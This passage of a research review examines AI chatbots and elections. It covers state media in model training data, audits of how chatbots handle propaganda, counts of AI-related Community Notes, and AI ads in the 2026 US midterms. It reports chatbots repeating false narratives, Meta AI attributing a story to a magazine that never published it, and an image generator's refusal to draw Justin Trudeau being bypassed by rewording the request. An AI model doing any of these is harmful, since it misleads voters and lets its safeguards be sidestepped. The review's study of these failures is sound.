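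The disagreement affects which remedy makes sense. If data voids are the main problem, more credible reporting on neglected subjects should help, and Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines work with news organizations to provide it. ISD recommends blocking a list of known sites, which would stop direct citations but could miss reposts like the Azerbaijani one.

### State media in training data

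*State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for the training route, though it concerns Chinese media and a different outcome. The researchers measured how favorably models described governments and leaders, and a model can give a favorable description without saying anything false.

They first showed that articles scripted or curated by the Chinese state appear in the datasets that developers use to train models. They then trained an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, further on this kind of material, and its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more positive. Finally, they asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and in English and got more positive answers in Chinese. Osmonbekov (2026) names GPT-4o and Claude Opus among the models that did this.

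The second step makes the argument persuasive. Chinese and English prompts could produce different answers for many reasons, including real differences of opinion among people who write in each language. The training experiment shows that state media can shift a model's answers, at least in the model the researchers modified. They could not repeat the experiment on the commercial systems, so state media's influence on those systems' answers remains an inference.

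They also compared countries and found that models were more favorable to governments in the languages of places with less media freedom. Clark and Kiderra report in *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* that the pattern held across 37 countries, but it is a correlation. NewsGuard similarly found that chatbots were more likely to repeat false pro-China claims in Mandarin than in English.

A government can influence chatbots this way without intending to. Beijing controls its media for domestic reasons, but that control still affects models trained on Chinese text. The *Nature* study shows that state material can influence a model through training, but it doesn't settle whether the Pravda network was built to do this or has succeeded.

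### Chatbots against search engines in 2026

The most recent of these audits is also the most favorable to chatbots. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote a neutral question and a leading one about each. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, for instance, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. The leading question was why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, and all six chatbots tested pointed out that the premise was wrong.

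An answer counted as a debunk if it challenged the claim at the start, accurately analyzed the claim or its sources in the body, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did only some of this was "muddled". The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. Meta AI got no credit for an answer about Ukrainian soldiers supposedly staying in France illegally, because it attributed the story to a real French magazine that had never published it and expressed doubt only in the sixth paragraph.

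The share of debunks is much higher than the 48% in NewsGuard's 2025 audit. Some of the difference may be real progress, but the two figures don't establish a trend because the claims, the scoring and the selection of chatbots all changed. NPR also tested only in English, which the *Nature* results suggest is an easier case for questions about China.

Unlike the earlier audits, this one compared AI answers with ordinary search results. NPR counted a search as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the false claim uncritically. It counted an AI answer as a failure only if it did not challenge the claim at all. Chatbots failed less often than search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than either, though Google's debunked most of the narratives while Bing's failed to debunk most of them. Chatbots and summaries mostly cited state-linked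 sites about as often as search engines did.

Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links. The objection about rarity also applies to the other audits here.

The NPR report also adds some support for the data void explanation. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found in a working paper that AI tools make more mistakes when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. He and other researchers also found that adding fact-checks to a model's training data can greatly improve its answers. In NPR's test, Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones did.

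Chatbots have particular trouble with new rumors because reliable reporting takes time to appear. On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Jessica Brandt, Wirtschafter's co-author on the state media studies, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from the video, which had links to Russia. She warned that a chatbot can give such a story more credibility than any social media post.

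## Counts and cases of AI-generated content in the 2024 elections and since

The Talarico video was one fake in one race, but Wirtschafter has also studied how much AI-generated material circulates. She first tried to estimate this in January 2024, in her Brookings report on the coming election year. A Google News search for "generative AI" and "elections" at the time returned about 29,200 articles from the previous twelve months. She checked whether AI-generated material was nearly as common as the warnings about it.

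### Notes and fact-checks up to January 2024

Wirtschafter downloaded the Community Notes data on January 24, 2024, the day after the New Hampshire primary, and searched the notes for words related to AI. Her search terms included "AI", "artificial intelligence", "deepfake", "generative", "generated", "ChatGPT", "Midjourney", "DALL-E", and the Spanish "inteligencia artificial" and its abbreviation "IA". She excluded the 2.2% of notes written in non-Latin alphabets.

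A little over 1% of the more than 300,000 notes written in the previous year, or more than 3,000, contained one of these terms. She then looked at about 1,300 claims that the fact-checking organization PolitiFact had rated false since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. PolitiFact used a term tied to AI generation in its assessments of 6% of them, or about 78.

The gap between 1% and 6% may be due more to differences between the two sources than to AI. A fact-check article is much longer than a note and has more room to mention AI in passing. PolitiFact's staff also choose which claims to write about, while eligible X users can propose a note on any post.

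Wirtschafter thought both figures were probably undercounts, because volunteers and fact-checkers review only part of what circulates. Her word list could also have missed some notes. She checked a random sample of 200 that an initial review had classed as unrelated to AI, and found no terms to add. Even with no misses in 200, the true miss rate could be as high as 1.5% (at 95% confidence), which would be more notes than the search found. Other errors inflate the count, because "generated" also appears in notes about revenue or electricity.

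Even a count two or three times higher would fit her conclusion that there was no "overwhelming flood" of generated content, and that recycled or miscaptioned images were circulating instead. The more serious limit is that the data end in January 2024, before India, Mexico, the European Union and the United States voted, so they don't show how the election year turned out.

Government Technology's *How the Election Misinformation Landscape Is Shifting*, an account of a Brookings panel, slightly overstated the finding. It reported that AI-generated media accounted for 1% of the posts X users had flagged as misleading, but Wirtschafter had counted notes that mention AI, not posts that contain AI-generated media.

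### Recordings from Slovakia, Argentina and New Hampshire

Wirtschafter argued that even a small amount of generated content can do damage, and her main examples are all audio. Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a clip spread in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-NATO party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to talk with a journalist about rigging the election and buying votes from the Roma minority. Thousands of people shared it, including a former member of parliament. Fact-checkers soon pointed to its odd sound, wording and rhythm. But Slovakia requires media outlets and politicians to stay silent about the election for the 48 hours before the vote, which held back the correction. Meta's policy at the time also did not cover faked audio.

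She wrote that the interference "upended" the election. The case is good evidence that a well-timed fake can spread faster than its correction, but it doesn't establish that the clip changed the result. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a review of the evidence on AI and elections, consider the clip's effect unclear. They think social divisions, distrust of institutions and pro-Russian sentiment probably explain both why it spread and why the pro-Russian candidate, Robert Fico, won. They quote the researchers Nadal and Jančárik, who called the idea that this was the first election swung by deepfakes "reductive". These arguments rest on context, not on a measurement of votes, so a small effect remains possible.

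A few days before the first round of Argentina's 2023 presidential election, recordings circulated in which Carlos Melconian, candidate Patricia Bullrich's choice for economy minister, seemed to speak crudely about women and offer government jobs in exchange for sex. Bullrich dismissed the recordings as fabricated, possibly with AI, but they may not have involved AI at all. Melconian at first kept silent and later avoided a denial, saying, "Even if it were me, what does this say? Nothing."

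When Wirtschafter wrote about "Melcogate", nobody had established whether the recordings were authentic, so Bullrich's claim that they were fake could have been either true or an example of the liar's dividend. The case does show that a politician can now make this claim and sound plausible. Wirtschafter also cites a survey experiment in which voters became more likely to support a politician who called a true scandal misinformation. A count of AI-generated content would miss the harm done when politicians dismiss real evidence as fake.

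The robocall that imitated Joe Biden instead aimed to keep Democrats at home. In a June 2024 Brookings podcast interview, *What role is AI playing in election disinformation?*, Wirtschafter noted that people exposed the call very quickly and that the Federal Communications Commission had proposed a fine of about $6 million. She expected quick exposure to be less common in local races, where there may be no newspaper to investigate a suspicious call. Her note counts also can't include phone calls unless someone posts a recording on X.

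### Remedies and their weak points

The January 2024 report proposes measures for AI developers, platforms, lawmakers and voters, and acknowledges problems with most of them. It recommends that developers watermark their tools' output and attach provenance data, a record of where and how someone made and edited a file. But a screenshot strips out provenance data, people can easily break watermarks, and some capable models won't have these safeguards. A problem for laws against deceptive deepfakes of candidates is that detection tools sometimes label real footage as fake and fake footage as real.

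Developers could also require extra checks for anyone who wants to generate a candidate's likeness, although smaller actors could avoid them by adapting open models. In the June interview, Wirtschafter described an image generator that refused to draw Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, but produced a close likeness when asked for someone who looked like the Canadian leader.

She recommended that platforms close the gaps in their manipulated media rules and share a database of known fakes, like the one they use for terrorist material. Both steps require spending on moderation staff, whom X and Meta had been cutting heavily. She also wanted officials and companies to teach voters to look for glitches such as extra fingers or unnatural pauses. She admitted that these clues were already unreliable and would become less useful.

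### Assessments after the 2024 votes

By the June interview, Taiwan, India, Mexico and the European Union had voted, and Wirtschafter saw "limited evidence of widespread adoption" of AI tools for disinformation. People had used deepfakes to try to create a scandal around the eventual winner in Taiwan and to fabricate endorsements from celebrities and dead public figures in India. Her one hopeful example was Belarus, where an AI-generated candidate could criticize the government without risking prison.

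Her next publication on the subject, Brookings' *What does the 2024 election mean for the future of AI governance*, which she co-wrote, compares the AI policies of the Trump and Biden administrations. It dates from before the vote, when Kamala Harris was still the "likely nominee". Wirtschafter assessed the whole year in her 2026 Brookings article on the Iran war, writing that AI-generated content was present in 2024 but did not derail elections around the world.

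Most of the counts that other groups made point the same way. The table puts several that Simon and Altay collected next to hers.

| Material | Number of items | Share involving or mentioning AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Notes on X, year to January 2024 | more than 300,000 | a little over 1% | Brookings |
| Claims PolitiFact rated false, November 2022 to January 2024 | about 1,300 | 6% | Brookings |
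| Viral WhatsApp messages, India | 1,858 | about 1% | Simon and Altay |
| Fact-checks by Logically Facts | 1,695 | 1.35% | Simon and Altay |
| Fact-checked content, Bangladesh | – | 1.9% | Simon and Altay |
| Fact-checked misinformation on Meta's platforms during elections | – | under 1% | Simon and Altay |
| US election misinformation tracked by the News Literacy Project | – | about 6% | Simon and Altay |

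The agreement is impressive given how different the material is, but these counts include only content that somebody recognized as AI-generated, so a fake that fooled everyone would be missing from all of them.

They also measure the number of items, not how many people saw them. The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026) summarizes research that found relatively little AI content in the Dutch election of October 2025, but some deepfake posts with 23 times the engagement of standard political content. That figure describes only the most successful posts, but a 1% share of posts could still be a much larger share of what people see.

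CSMaP had difficulty collecting examples of AI use in the 2024 US campaign, and its archive reached only 71. Political consultants sent in very little, so research assistants searched Meta's and Google's political ad libraries. They had to do this by hand, looking for a small gray line that read "digitally created", because the downloadable data had no field for AI. Three other trackers also had fewer than 100 examples each, and a Purdue University team that included posts by ordinary users had just under 500, going back to 2017. None of these totals can be turned into a rate. CSMaP's archive contained mostly open propaganda and satire, with few attempts to deceive voters.

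Simon and Altay are more confident than CSMaP that AI made little difference, partly because their argument doesn't depend on finding every fake. They argue that persuading voters is hard with any tool, and cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. They add that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, the effect would have shown up even in poor data, for example as unexplained gaps between polls and results. They accept that subtler effects could have gone unnoticed.

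This argument is strong for national elections, where voters already know a lot about the candidates, but weaker for the local races that worry Wirtschafter and that CSMaP had hoped to document. Simon and Altay acknowledge that AI content could have more influence where little other information circulates.

PolitiFact, whose fact-checks Wirtschafter had counted, published its own assessment in December 2024. *Not the AI election* reaches the conclusion in its title and also notes that sixteen states had passed laws on AI in elections and campaigns. Precautions like these may partly explain AI's limited role in 2024, in which case that year is a poor guide to elections with fewer of them.

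### The rise in AI-related notes by early 2026

Wirtschafter returned to the Community Notes data for her Brookings article on the Iran war. Notes that referred to AI had made up 1.5% of all notes at the time of the 2024 US election, but their share stayed around 7–8% for two months in early 2026. Users had written more than 5,000 such notes since the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, the highest level since generative AI tools became widely available.

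The war accounts for only part of this. The share was already rising, with surges after the terrorist attack at Bondi Beach in Australia and after violence involving US immigration agents in Minnesota. Wirtschafter searched only for terms about AI, not Iran, so the 5,000 notes presumably include many on other subjects.

These notes are still only allegations. A keyword search counts correct claims that a video is AI-generated, false claims that real footage is, and rebuttals of those false claims. The false claims may well have increased during the war, when, as Wirtschafter reports, some open-source investigators used supposed AI detectors to deny that authentic images were real. Part of the rise could therefore reflect growing suspicion rather than more AI-generated content.

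Fakes that nobody recognizes, on the other hand, make the count too low. Asking a chatbot probably won't help much. In *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, Ahmed (2026) and his colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, found that most of the popular chatbots they tested could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when the chatbots had made the content themselves. Text is even harder to spot. Ahmed describes an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to write almost 100 news stories under the names of seven invented reporters, some of which legitimate outlets published. OpenAI detected the operation, but a reader of one of those stories would have had little reason to write a note about AI.

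The word lists from 2024 and 2026 also differ, so the early figure of about 1% is a poor baseline for the later ones. Wirtschafter drew up the 2026 list with help from Anthropic's Claude. The newer list adds company and model names such as "openai", "claude", "gemini", "bard" and "palm", along with "chatbot", "bot" and "bots". But social media users have long accused accounts of being bots without necessarily meaning generative AI, and "palm" can also mean a tree.

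The search must have matched whole words, because also counting notes with words like "claim", which contains "ai", would have produced a share far higher than 8%. Notes in Italian or French could still inflate the total unless she excluded them, since "ai" is an ordinary word in Italian and part of the French "j'ai" ("I have"). But the new list drops "IA" and "inteligencia artificial", so it would miss many Spanish notes that the old one caught.

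The 1.5% and 7–8% figures appear in the same article and presumably come from the same list, so the new vocabulary probably didn't cause the roughly fivefold increase between them. Running both lists over the whole period would show whether it did.

A change in who writes the notes is harder to correct for. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, reports that six AI writers run by X now dominate the program. The 2024 notes recorded what human volunteers found suspicious, while the later data increasingly reflect what X's software selects. A change in the software's settings could raise or lower the share of notes about AI even if what people post stays the same.

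Some evidence of actual AI use in the war doesn't depend on the notes. Wirtschafter cites a report that traced a deepfake campaign to the Iranian regime through identical videos and captions, synchronized posting times and shared clusters of hashtags. AI-generated videos of invented attacks drew millions of views in the first two weeks. In her view, what's new is that a government at a military disadvantage has made such material part of its war effort.

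### The 2026 midterms

In the US midterm elections of November 3, 2026, the clearest change from 2024 was in ads that campaigns and their allies openly paid for. By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) had identified at least 164 political ads made or enhanced with AI. By mid-October, the project had counted 220 ads and at least $137 million in spending, according to Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026). After the vote, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that 90% of the ads had come from Republican-affiliated groups and that spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 level.

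That multiple implies a total of about $60,000 for 2024. The real figure was probably higher, since CSMaP had so much trouble finding AI ads that year, but no plausible correction would erase the increase. The totals include ads that used AI only in part, so they don't measure spending on deepfakes.

More than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure, according to a report covered in Rogelberg's (2026) *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. Even a disclosure may not help much. The Express Tribune (2026) described a realistic deepfake ad, based on a candidate's old social media posts, with "AI-generated" in easily missed type in a lower corner. No federal rule restricted AI in political messages, which left a patchwork of largely untested state laws.

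The ads don't seem to have decided the elections. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported that Republicans bought most of these ads and lost heavily, and that their strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won his Senate race in Texas. These results are evidence against a large effect, but they can't rule out a small one, because nobody knows how Talarico would have done without the deepfakes. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, still list AI's effectiveness as a fundamental open question.

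Community Notes gave voters limited protection against false claims on X. NewsGuard reviewed posts with false claims about the midterms, whether or not they involved AI, and found that 93.1% had no note, according to EconoTimes' *NewsGuard Says X Left 93.1% of False Midterm Claims Unflagged* (2026). Some of those posts may have had proposed notes that X never displayed.

Her method doesn't yet work on Meta, which has replaced its US fact-checking program with its own Community Notes. Meta's public dashboard links to only about 40 recent notes, but for *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians*, Mantzarlis (2026) found a data feed behind the dashboard and collected 6,519 notes from the month before the vote. About a quarter were about US politics, and many of those offered opinion or unnecessary context instead of a fact-check. The feed contains only notes that raters found helpful,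 so it lacks the hidden notes that Wirtschafter can search on X.
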